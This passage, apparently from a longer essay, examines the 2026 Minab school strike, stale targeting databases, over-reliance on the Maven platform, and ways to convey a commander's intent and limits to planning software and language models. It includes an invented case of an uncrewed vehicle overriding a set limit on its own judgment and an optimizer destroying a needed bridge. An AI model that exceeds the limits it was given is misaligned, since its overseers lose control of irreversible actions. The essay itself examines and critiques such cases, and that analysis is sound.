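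AI could widen the accountability gap in two ways. It spreads a decision over more people, so the engineer, the data manager, the analyst and the approving officer can each say they reasonably relied on someone else. It also makes carelessness harder to prove, because an investigator has to reconstruct what the screen displayed, how long the officer looked at it and which version of the model was running. A headquarters can reduce the second problem by setting up the system, before any strike, to record those details with the name of the person who approved it.

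## Keeping the machine's picture of the battlefield current

A log of who approved a strike and what the screen displayed can show an investigator that an officer saw the word "warehouse", but not why the word was still there months after the building had become a clinic. To find that out, the investigator has to trace the label back to whoever wrote it, perhaps ten years earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab that a military database still listed as a military site.

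### How a fact reaches a target list

Suppose the town beside the bridge converts its warehouse into a clinic in March. First, someone has to collect evidence of the change, such as a satellite image of the building or an informant's report of patients queuing outside. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) provides and examines the satellite images that American staffs use. An image can sit in an archive for years before anyone studies the relevant part of it.

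An analyst then has to notice the change, work out what it means and write it down. A new door and a coat of paint could belong to a clinic or a barracks.

The entry has to reach the authoritative database, the one staffs are supposed to use to develop targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the American database. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) explains that each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number and that one agency is responsible for updating the record under that number. If an analyst stores a correct observation somewhere else, the record doesn't change.

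Maven then shows the record on its map, alongside live video and other data. Finally, the staff draws up a target list, which may give only the site's name, category, coordinates and priority.

A record's age can disappear at any of these steps. A platform that copies the database every night may stamp each record with the date of the copy. An analyst who glances at a new photograph and marks the site "no change" gives the record a new review date, even if the analyst only looked at the roof. On the map, a category assigned in 2012 may have the same symbol as one assigned this morning. A record's source can disappear too. If the warehouse label rests on one photograph and three later reports repeat it, an officer may count four confirmations instead of one.

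Later reviewers often can't correct a wrong label, because they receive it without the evidence behind it. A lawyer who reads that a building is an enemy weapons store will advise that the brigade may attack it, which is correct advice only if the label is right.

### A base that became a school

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school shared a block with buildings of the naval arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Those buildings were a lawful target, according to Just Security, an online legal journal. The school building had once been part of the same base.

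Three news organizations have dated the separation from satellite images, and their dates roughly agree. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to the following months. A Bloomberg investigation, published by the Los Angeles Times in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), found that the work ended in 2017. By then the watchtowers near the building were gone. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Officials briefed on the military's inquiry told the Times that the building had not always been a school, and nobody has established exactly when it opened.

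The information was also available without satellite imagery. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database, officials told Bloomberg. Analysts looked at the building again several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report.

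That database is MIDB, the Modernized Integrated Database. It dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its data by hand. The DIA is replacing it with MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, which should automate much of the work, but the transition is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. The problem predates the Iran war, as some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about these flaws, a spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of its analysts.

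Two pieces from the same Substack newsletter guess at how several reviews could have missed a soccer pitch. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* assumes that a single number covered the whole compound, in which case an analyst might have checked only that the base was still a base. *Oops we did it again* suggests that reviewers mark such compounds "no change" even though one corner has become a school. But one of the Post's sources said that the military had identified the building itself as a factory. Another source mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether someone had confused the two.

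The DIA's priorities probably mattered as well. The Times reports that the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, while President Trump made Iran's navy a top target. Planners therefore needed good records on sites that the agency had watched less closely. Other wars are likely to produce the same mismatch, since a new enemy or objective suddenly makes neglected records important.

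The Decoder, citing the Times, says the imagery used for the target was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already visible. If the figure is right, someone could have corrected the label by looking at the existing photograph, without needing a newer one.

### The first day of the war

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalize targets. In earlier conflicts, staffs had spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the operation's objectives. This time they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. They entered the Minab site into the platform with its old classification, and it appeared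 among the recommended targets for the first day.

Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a strike. Confidence in the site's classification remained high throughout these reviews, according to The New Indian Express, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, should have exposed the mistake, but American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, The Decoder reports, but it remains unclear whether Central Command vetted the target. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again.

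Staffs have other chances to catch a stale record. Intelligence officers are expected to check old DIA data against NGA imagery. Human reviewers usually look over a planned target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti, and can send anything odd to software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who sees only the outdated information has little reason to suspect a problem and ask for the comparison.

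There may also have been explicit warnings. CNN reported in July that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three sources. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* adds that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and cites two sources who said this contributed directly to the strike. If the account is correct, the military had a working warning system and chose to override it. Neither outlet says whether the Minab record itself carried a warning, or who dismissed it.

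Central Command's civilian harm mitigation team had also shrunk from ten people to one when Hegseth cut such teams by about 90% across the department. Michigan Public (2026) says these teams work with commanders on target planning and make sure that targets are military sites. Former personnel told ProPublica that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that no member of the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had not involved the team. The team's review had become routine but was never mandatory, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the error.

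The accounts of the planning come mainly from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. The strike is better documented. It happened on a Saturday morning, about an hour after the bombing began. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a father told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and that the first missile hit while he was waiting at the door. A government-linked media organization sat in on his interview. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post identified what appeared to be a Tomahawk striking a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

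Nobody has published an independent count of the dead. AFP could not reach the site to verify the toll, according to its *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, an Iranian-American journalist said that all the numbers came from the Iranian government and asked why boys would have been at a girls' school, though the father in the Post's account was looking for his two sons. Other figures appear in ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), on the Bulgarian news site Fakti, and in Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

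| Deaths | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|
| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg's investigation in the Los Angeles Times |
| More than 165 | ABC News, in June |
| At least 175, many or most of them children | Iranian officials and state media in March, according to The New York Times and The Washington Post |
| 175, including 168 schoolgirls | Iranian authorities, according to Fakti |
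| 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all | Iranian state media, according to Cohen |

The Iranian totals differ slightly, but even the lowest count of children killed makes this the deadliest American targeting error for children this century, according to Bloomberg.

### An unpublished investigation

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Trump nonetheless blamed Iran in early March, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility.

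After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, DIA analysts usually go through all the relevant images and other intelligence. Analysts finished the first two stages within a week, and the results pointed to an American strike on the school, according to Cohen. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third. One source said it could have run alongside the formal investigation. An American official disagreed, saying the investigation was meant to replace it and had to be independent of the agencies involved in the strike.

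Hegseth had announced that investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, in March, and the findings reached the command in April. The official attributed the later delay to the need to look further into failures going back years. Sources also told CNN that Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. Commanders still striking Iran may therefore have had no access to lessons that could have prevented another mistake.

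In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. The House defense bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also sought its release. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it.

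Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports. If the commanders did dismiss warnings about old data, the government will find it harder to call the error an honest one.

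### Bad records or too much trust in software

In March, most informed accounts blamed people and their records. Officials told the New York Times that the error was a common human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war. A former senior defense official told the Post that the site had probably been on a list already. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can take in far more information than analysts can. That is plausible for a program set up to compare old and new images, but nobody has shown that the software in use in February was doing so at Minab.

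The United States had made the same kind of error without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation were also describing outdated intelligence to Bloomberg, but they added that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. Those users expected the platform to flag stale information and inconsistencies, though it isn't clear why.

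A spokesperson for Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into the platform or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. That weakens Palantir's defense somewhat, at least as a matter of design, because a supplier that knows its users expect a check should either provide one or say clearly on the screen that there is none.

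None of this reporting shows that an AI system chose the school independently. The New Indian Express says so directly, and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that there is no evidence of a malfunction. But the software's part in the ranking remains uncertain. The Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked targets by importance. The Times reported that Central Command officers created the coordinates, and that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. Maven could have raised the site's priority without having put it on the target list.

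The two explanations fit together fairly well. People and an old database produced the false label. Misplaced trust in software may explain why so few people questioned the label, and the software's speed helped a headquarters approve more targets than it could examine. Some officers in 2026 seem to have assumed that Maven had verified the site, much as military planners in 1999 assumed that the CIA had verified theirs.

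CNN's account is harder to reconcile with the rest, because waiting for a warning that never comes is a different mistake from dismissing one. Both could have happened in different offices, or the alerts may have been in a system that Maven's users didn't see. The logs would resolve much of this if they show which warnings appeared, who saw them and who closed them. Until this is resolved, the later account deserves more weight than the preliminary one, though both come from anonymous officials who may have reasons to protect a program or a commander.

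### What Central Command and Palantir changed

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of another Bloomberg report. Analysts now get help judging whether a building has a military or civilian use, and they see more open-source intelligence (information anyone can obtain). Central Command has also tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

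Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an officer removes the school from that day's list, someone must also amend the underlying record. Otherwise the next staff to use the database will get the old label, because the correction exists only in Maven, much as the 2019 analyst's remarks existed only in a separate tool.

### How quickly records go wrong

A small calculation shows how much a list can decay when nobody maintains it. The figures are invented. Suppose that 1% of the sites on a target list change use each year, and that the staff last checked every record seven years ago. The chance that a given site has not changed is 0.99 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 0.932. So about 6.8% of the records are wrong, or 68 in a list of 1,000. (The answer is a little under 7% because some sites change more than once.)

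| Years since the last check | Wrong records in a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 7 | 68 |
| 10 | 96 |
| 20 | 182 |

Nobody has published the real rate for Iranian military sites. If it were 2%, a list of the same age would contain about 132 wrong records. The rate will vary between sites, because a missile silo rarely becomes anything else, while offices and warehouses on the edge of a growing town often change hands.

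A wrong record doesn't always mean a civilian target. A barracks may have become a fuel depot, which the staff could still lawfully attack. If one changed site in ten had become civilian, the list of 1,000 would include about seven such places. A commander could truthfully say that the intelligence was more than 99% accurate in ruling out civilian sites, but a force that struck the whole list in a day would hit all seven.

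The same calculation can help a staff decide which records to check first. Suppose the staff last checked 800 of the records two years ago and the other 200 twenty years ago. At the same 1% rate, about 16 of the 800 and 36 of the 200 are wrong. If the staff had time to check only 200 records, it would find about 10 errors by picking them at random and about 36 by starting with those checked longest ago. To do that, it needs to know when each record was last checked.

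### Remedies and their limits

*Age stamps.* Each record should carry the date someone last confirmed what the site is used for. The date of the newest photograph is also useful, but the staff should record it separately. The date a computer last copied the file is of no use here. The analyst should also note what he or she checked, for example "compared entrances and yard with 2024 image", because "no change" doesn't help the next reviewer. A recent date makes a record look reliable, but a building can change use in a week, especially in a war that drives people from their homes. A staff could set shorter expiry dates for sites near housing than for remote ones.

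An officer briefing a language model should date each fact and name its source. The model was trained on text that ends at some date, and unless someone supplies newer information, it may describe a town as it was before the war. An entry such as "The building by the bridge was a warehouse in the 2021 survey; nobody has checked since" gives the model, and anyone who reads its plan, a reason to treat the building with care.

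*Linked databases.* A link between the 2019 analyst's tool and MIDB might have shown the remarks to the people who chose targets. This is the most obvious repair, but the history of MARS suggests that it will be slow. When two linked databases disagree, someone also needs the time and authority to decide which is right. If the software just keeps the newest entry, a careless update can erase more careful work. A link can also copy one analyst's error into three places, which then looks like agreement. The software should show both entries, with their dates and authors, until a named person settles the matter.

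The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. An internet search could have turned up the school at Minab. The method takes little effort and can cover a whole target list overnight. It will work less well where few schools and clinics are listed online, and a missing entry doesn't prove that a site is neither. An enemy could also register a false school at a missile depot, but this would usually only cause a delay while someone checks, which is much less harmful than hitting a real school.

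False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tool catches 90% of the 68 wrong records and also flags 5% of the 932 correct ones. The staff gets 61 real warnings and 47 false ones, and the tool misses seven wrong records. A staff with a few days can check a hundred or so flags. The seven missed records are dangerous because officers may trust a target more once the tool has passed it. Users at Central Command expected Maven to catch stale data before Palantir had built the functions that now look for it, so they are likely to expect even more of Maven now. Palantir or the Pentagon could help by publishing how many known errors the new functions miss in tests.

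*Mandatory vetting of old entries.* A commander could forbid any strike on a planned target unless an analyst has confirmed what it is used for within, say, the past 90 days. CNN's account suggests that a warning would not be enough, because people in a hurry will dismiss it. An automatic hold would be stronger. It would remove expired records from the strike list, and only a named officer outside the team that has to fill the list could restore them. Staff under pressure might still renew hundreds of entries with a few clicks, so the analyst should have to record the evidence each time.

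Staff can vet a building in peacetime if it has been on a target list for a decade, and they know roughly when a planned campaign will begin. The usual objection, that war doesn't allow time for vetting, has some force for a rocket launcher that may drive away in ten minutes but much less for such a building. A commander who can't get through the whole list can strike the verified targets first, though this loses some surprise.

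Vetting also needs trained people, and the US military has let their numbers fall. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said targeting had become a dying career field over two decades of counterterrorism. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

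## Telling the machine the purpose and limits of an operation

With enough trained analysts, a headquarters could get every label on its target list right, and the screen would show a clinic beside the bridge. The software would still have the operation's purpose and limits only if an officer had written them down. Officers get little practice at this because the orders they write for each other leave so much out.

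### What an order leaves unsaid

A captain who reads "seize the bridge by 0600" fills in the rest from training. Designers of order languages for computers have had to list what such an order leaves out. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, point out that a commander can give a single term to a unit that plans for itself and let it choose the method. For a robot that can't plan, someone may have to break the same term down into steps for each vehicle. Language models can now draft those steps, so people have less of this work to do than in 2009.

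In orders passed between machines, a limit has to be written as a separate task, such as "do not cross phase line alpha" (a phase line is a line on the map used to coordinate movement). Tolk and colleagues call this a negative task. Doctrine usually settles what an artillery battery does when a second call for fire arrives while it is answering the first, but a machine needs an explicit rule, for example to compare the priorities of the two calls. An officer can judge whether supplies are "sufficient to enable the attack", but a machine needs a quantity of fuel and ammunition, which depends on the terrain, the weather and the enemy. Even "where" is ambiguous, because a location in an order can mean where the unit is or where it should act.

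*Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, by the US Army officer Lawrence Shattuck, describes an experiment suggesting that officers, like machines, can misunderstand a commander's intent. Four battalion commanders and their staffs each wrote an order for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back. Afterward, each company commander received two surprise reports. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, it had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders had already said what they expected their subordinates to do in each situation.

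The responses matched in 17 of 32 cases. Three of those matches were luck, and in three more the battalion commander had accepted a substantially different decision because the subordinate's reasoning was broadly right, which leaves 11. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, but the data showed no link between that time and success. In some pairs, the two officers disagreed about what doctrinal terms meant. For example, Shattuck says that a subordinate who defines "delay" differently from the commander could make the wrong decision. The successful officers referred to the intent statement before deciding, which the unsuccessful ones generally did not do.

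The sample was only sixteen company commanders, but the result suggests that it is fairer to compare a machine with trained officers than to expect perfect understanding, which these officers didn't reach after a week of preparation.

### Order languages

One way to remove ambiguity from orders is to write them in a formal language instead of ordinary prose. The US military began developing Battle Management Language partly for training exercises in which staffs command simulated units. Much of an order already traveled between computers in messages with fixed fields, but the execution paragraph, which contains the intent and the tasks, was free text that a simulation couldn't process. Battle Management Language gives that paragraph a fixed vocabulary and grammar. A later version was meant for coalitions, whose members use different command systems.

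The basic sentence answers five questions: who, what, where, when and why. Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb developed this into a full grammar, which also identifies who is giving the order and has a place for the commander's intent. Here is the bridge order in a simplified, invented version of the style:

> Seize; from brigade; to 2nd Battalion; object: bridge; where: town; no later than 0600; why: to enable task 7; label: task 4.

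Task 7 is the brigade's crossing. Because the "why" entry refers to another task by its label, software can follow the link and find that the crossing depends on the bridge. If a later plan has the bridge demolished before task 7, the software can detect the conflict by comparing the times. It can also reject an order whose "why" is blank, whereas an order written as an email can be sent without a reason.

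The language has a limited vocabulary. It probably has no verb for the government's hope of winning over the people of the province, which also has no start time or grid reference. Officers also have to learn the language or fill in forms that produce it. Tolk and colleagues concede that it can't dictate how the receiving system carries out a task. Two systems can both parse "delay" without error and still act differently, because each runs whatever its programmers wrote under that name, a problem similar to the one Shattuck's officers had in English.

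### The bridge as a calculation

Planning software often compares courses of action by scoring each one with a formula called an objective function. Hard constraints rule out some options before the scoring begins. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) similarly represents commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints.

Suppose an enemy column is driving toward a bridge from the east, and the battalion's staff tells the software to delay it for as long as possible. The software finds that destroying the bridge would delay the column by 12 hours, while blocking the approach road with mines and felled trees would delay it by 8. It chooses to destroy the bridge, which the brigade's own tanks need in two days.

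The software optimized correctly. Its estimates may be accurate and its map up to date, but nobody had told it that losing the bridge mattered. A more powerful optimizer with the same instruction would make the same choice faster.

The staff can repair the formula by adding a penalty, *w*, for losing the bridge:

score = hours of delay − *w* if the bridge is lost

The score for destroying the bridge is now 12 − *w*, and the score for blocking the road is still 8, so blocking the road scores higher once *w* exceeds 4 hours.

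| Penalty *w* (hours) | Destroy the bridge | Block the approach | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | Destroy |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | Destroy |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | Block |
| 20 | −8 | 8 | Block |

The penalty is in hours because it represents how much delay the commander would accept to keep the bridge. A staff officer can ask the commander directly whether the column could arrive four hours later if that saved the bridge. If the commander says yes without hesitation, the exact figure hardly matters, since penalties of 10 and 50 hours produce the same plan.

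The exact penalty starts to matter when the software finds a third option. Suppose engineers could drop a single span of the bridge, which would delay the column by 11 hours and take the brigade a day to repair. The staff counts this as half a loss, so the option scores 11 − *w*/2. For any *w* between 2 and 6, that beats both of the other options. A staff that had chosen a penalty of 5, safely above the old threshold, would now get a plan to damage the bridge. Software that generates its own options will keep finding cases like this, so the penalty needs rechecking whenever the list of options grows.

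The staff could instead forbid any damage to the bridge. A hard constraint is easy to state and check, but it amounts to an unlimited penalty, so the software would protect the bridge even if the column were about to cross it and overrun the brigade. Constraints suit limits that nobody may trade away, such as the protection of the clinic. If hitting the clinic only carried a penalty in hours, a large enough military gain could outweigh it. The law and the rules of engagement therefore belong in the constraints, while preferences can go into the weights.

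### Playbooks

A battle is a bad time to work out one's priorities by filling in weights. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed doing more of the work beforehand, using a sports team's playbook as the model. A team rehearses its plays so that a player only has to call one by name during the game. In the proposed system, the supervisor and the machine share named task templates, each made up of smaller tasks. The supervisor can call a whole play and leave the details to the machine, or specify some of the steps. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

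The battalion might have a play called "hold crossing", for which the officer supplies a place and a duration. The template adds the other instructions: watch both approaches, block the road on the enemy's side, leave the bridge intact, and report when the enemy comes within five kilometers. The officer doesn't have to remember to protect the bridge, because someone with more time wrote that into the play. This way of instructing a machine is the closest to the shared procedures of a battalion that has practiced river crossings together.

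Some evidence supports the idea. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested an interface of this kind with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person directs a team of robots. The researchers reported better performance but described the evidence as initial. A game has fixed rules and a known goal, so the result is weak evidence about operations in which the commander's aims change.

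A play also covers only the situations its writers foresaw. An officer in a hurry will call the play with the closest name and get all its defaults, including the wrong ones. If the brigade has to retreat and wants the bridge destroyed, for example, calling "hold crossing" will leave it intact for the enemy.

### Plain language

Language models let a staff skip the special vocabulary, and American planning software has moved in this direction. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge among the American programs that explicitly use language models. Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building it under an award made in March 2025. The American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific have piloted it to war-game, generate courses of action and plan whole campaigns.

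Compare the original instruction, "delay the enemy column as long as possible", with a fuller one, also invented:

> Delay the enemy column as long as possible. Our tanks must cross the bridge in two days, so the bridge and the road east of it must be usable by then. Plan no strikes within 200 meters of the clinic. We have not checked the ford since the rain. Tell us if your plan depends on the ford.

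The brief took a minute to write. It can include facts that don't fit any field on a form, such as a governor's anger about last week's shelling. The staff can also attach the brigade's order unchanged.

Nothing enforces an instruction in a prompt. It only makes some outputs more likely, whereas a constraint in an optimizer removes an option. With the same prompt, the plan may respect the 200 meters on one run and not on the next. Polite military phrasing is also risky. An officer who writes "avoid damage to the bridge if possible" may mean "ask me first", but the model may treat it as a mild preference. When the prompt leaves something out, the model tends to fill the gap with something plausible and continue.

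Several researchers have therefore tried to let people write freely and then convert the text into a stricter format. The 2022 work on strategic intent presented one of the first complete systems for turning unstructured language into goals and constraints. *MinionsLLM* (2025), which is not a military project, lets a user direct several agents in plain language and uses a formal grammar to make the result a behavior tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions for the agents to follow. The grammar guarantees only that the tree is well formed, so a tree containing "If the enemy reaches the bridge, destroy the bridge" would pass whether or not the user wanted the bridge destroyed.

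Somebody still has to read the content, but an officer can check a list of a dozen goals and limits much faster than three pages of prose. The sensible arrangement for a staff today is probably for officers to write in plain language, the model to convert what they write into a list, an officer to correct the list, and a separate program to block any plan that breaks a hard limit.

### A backbrief from the machine

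Grant could tell from Sherman's reply to his letter whether Sherman had understood it. A machine can give a backbrief too, but a language model that repeats an order word for word shows only that it received the text. The commander needs the machine to restate the order in terms of this operation and to include whatever it has added. For the bridge, a useful backbrief might contain the following.

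| Part | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Delay the column so that the brigade can cross the bridge in two days |
| Assumptions | The column will stay on the main road; the ford is too deep for its trucks |
| Limits | Bridge intact; east road clear again in two days; no strikes within 200 meters of the clinic |
| Not told | Whether the commander would accept damage to the bridge if the column were about to cross; where the neighboring battalion is |

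The last row is the most valuable and the hardest to get right. Software can't list everything it lacks, but it can report which of the five paragraphs of an operation order are blank and mark each point where it filled a gap with an assumption. With the first, one-line instruction, a blank next to "how the task fits the wider operation" might have prompted someone to mention the crossing.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a hospital. While comparing routes, the vehicle asks the commander how much risk is acceptable. Before it leaves, it gives a backbrief that confirms the mission, the chosen route and the main constraints.

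Shattuck's results suggest that having the machine restate the purpose isn't enough. His company commanders had all briefed their plans back, but misunderstandings still came out when the situation changed. A staff can borrow his method. It writes two short situation reports, one in which the task has become impossible and one in which the machine has finished early. The commander notes the right response to each before the staff gives the reports to the machine. Suppose the first report says that the approach road can't be blocked after all, and the machine responds by destroying the bridge. The staff has then found a misunderstanding that the machine's restatement of the purpose had hidden. The check takes perhaps ten minutes, so it suits a planned operation better than a fleeting target.

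A good backbrief doesn't guarantee that the plan will follow it. A language model can restate the limit around the clinic perfectly and then place a strike inside it. People are also quick to assume that a machine understands them. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, the formula that guided its training. The soldiers could easily conclude that it had bonded with him. A courteous, well-organized backbrief may similarly lead a colonel to believe that the model has understood the order.

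### Building human choices in beforehand

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape every automated decision from the start. They describe the usual answer, that a person must approve every lethal strike, as "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the person fewer options. Approving every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive.

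They borrow their mathematics from signal processing, treating the machine's behavior as a mixture of slow and fast components, A(*f*), where *f* is frequency. The slow components reflect lasting influences such as the commander's intent and policy, and the fast ones are reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each component according to the mission and the acceptable risk, much as an audio engineer turns down the treble. The result is the system's actual behavior, S(*f*), although the caption to the piece's diagram uses S(*f*) for the supervisor's constraints. The piece reports no tests.

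The analogy also seems to sort decisions by their speed, which is the wrong property. Destroying a bridge is a single, deliberate act that a planner might consider for hours, so a filter that holds back fast reactions would let it through. The act is dangerous because nobody can undo it and the brigade needs the bridge.

Without the analogy, the proposal amounts to choosing *w* and the constraints early and carefully. The main objection is that nobody can specify intent fully in advance. As Shattuck explains, a senior commander writes the intent before the fighting, with a certain battle in mind. If the battle goes that way, nobody needs to refer to the statement. It becomes important only when events depart from the plan, and by then the circumstances it was written for have gone. The same applies to a weight. Suppose the brigade cancels the crossing on the second morning. The penalty for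 losing the bridge should fall at once, perhaps to zero, but the software keeps the old value until somebody changes it.

Annett and Giordano could reply that their weights are meant to vary with context. That helps with changes someone anticipated, but the designers still have to decide which changes should alter the weights. This requires the same kind of forecast that the officer made when writing the intent.

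Their criticism of last-minute approval is stronger than their remedy. If an officer sees only the top five of forty candidates, the ranking does need to reflect the commander's priorities. But their argument doesn't show that building in those priorities can replace keeping a person at the irreversible step, so both are needed. They are right that responsibility then extends to the people who configure the system, because the officer who sets *w* partly decides later strikes.

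### Which parts of mission command carry over

*Meaningful Human Command* makes a related criticism of "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must be able to supervise a system and intervene in time. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this control fails when an enemy jams the link to the machine, and that it makes little sense to buy autonomous machines and then supervise them constantly. They want commanders to treat machines more like subordinates under mission command, giving them a purpose and limits but letting them choose the method.

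They then ask which principles of mission command apply to a machine, and revise the answers that the analyst Robert Bunker gave in 2020.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some contexts | Yes, in a working sense |
| Commander's intent | In some contexts | Yes |
| Mission orders | In some contexts | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In some contexts | Yes, within set bounds |
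| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust is impossible because the machine can't trust anyone. The commander can still develop confidence in the machine from its record, and the paper treats that confidence as enough for bounded tasks. The paper uses "shared understanding" to mean that the machine has a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints, but doesn't understand them as a human would.

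The case for the upgrades relies largely on the story of the wounded soldier. The commander picks the middle of three routes, partly hidden under trees, and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report back if its risk of detection rises above normal, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. When it starts to raise dust that could reveal its position, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

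The story is a very good example of how to write limits. Each limit has a number or a trigger, and the vehicle can tell which decisions belong to someone else. The story is much weaker as evidence. The vehicle interprets the commander's intent correctly because the story was written that way, yet the paper relies on it to raise four ratings to "yes". The paper also acknowledges that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has formalized or even defined the machine's part. Bunker's more tentative ratings seem to fit the evidence better.

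The rating for risk acceptance also looks too favorable. Machines can estimate risks, often better than people can, but in mission command, accepting a risk means being accountable for the result, and that accountability stays with the commander who sent the vehicle.

In taking the detour, the vehicle overrode a limit because it judged that the larger purpose required it. Most readers will be glad that it did, but they would not be if the limit had been the 200 meters around the clinic. A human driver would know without being told which limits may give way to the purpose when nobody can be reached and which never may, but an order to a machine has to specify them.

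### What secrecy keeps out

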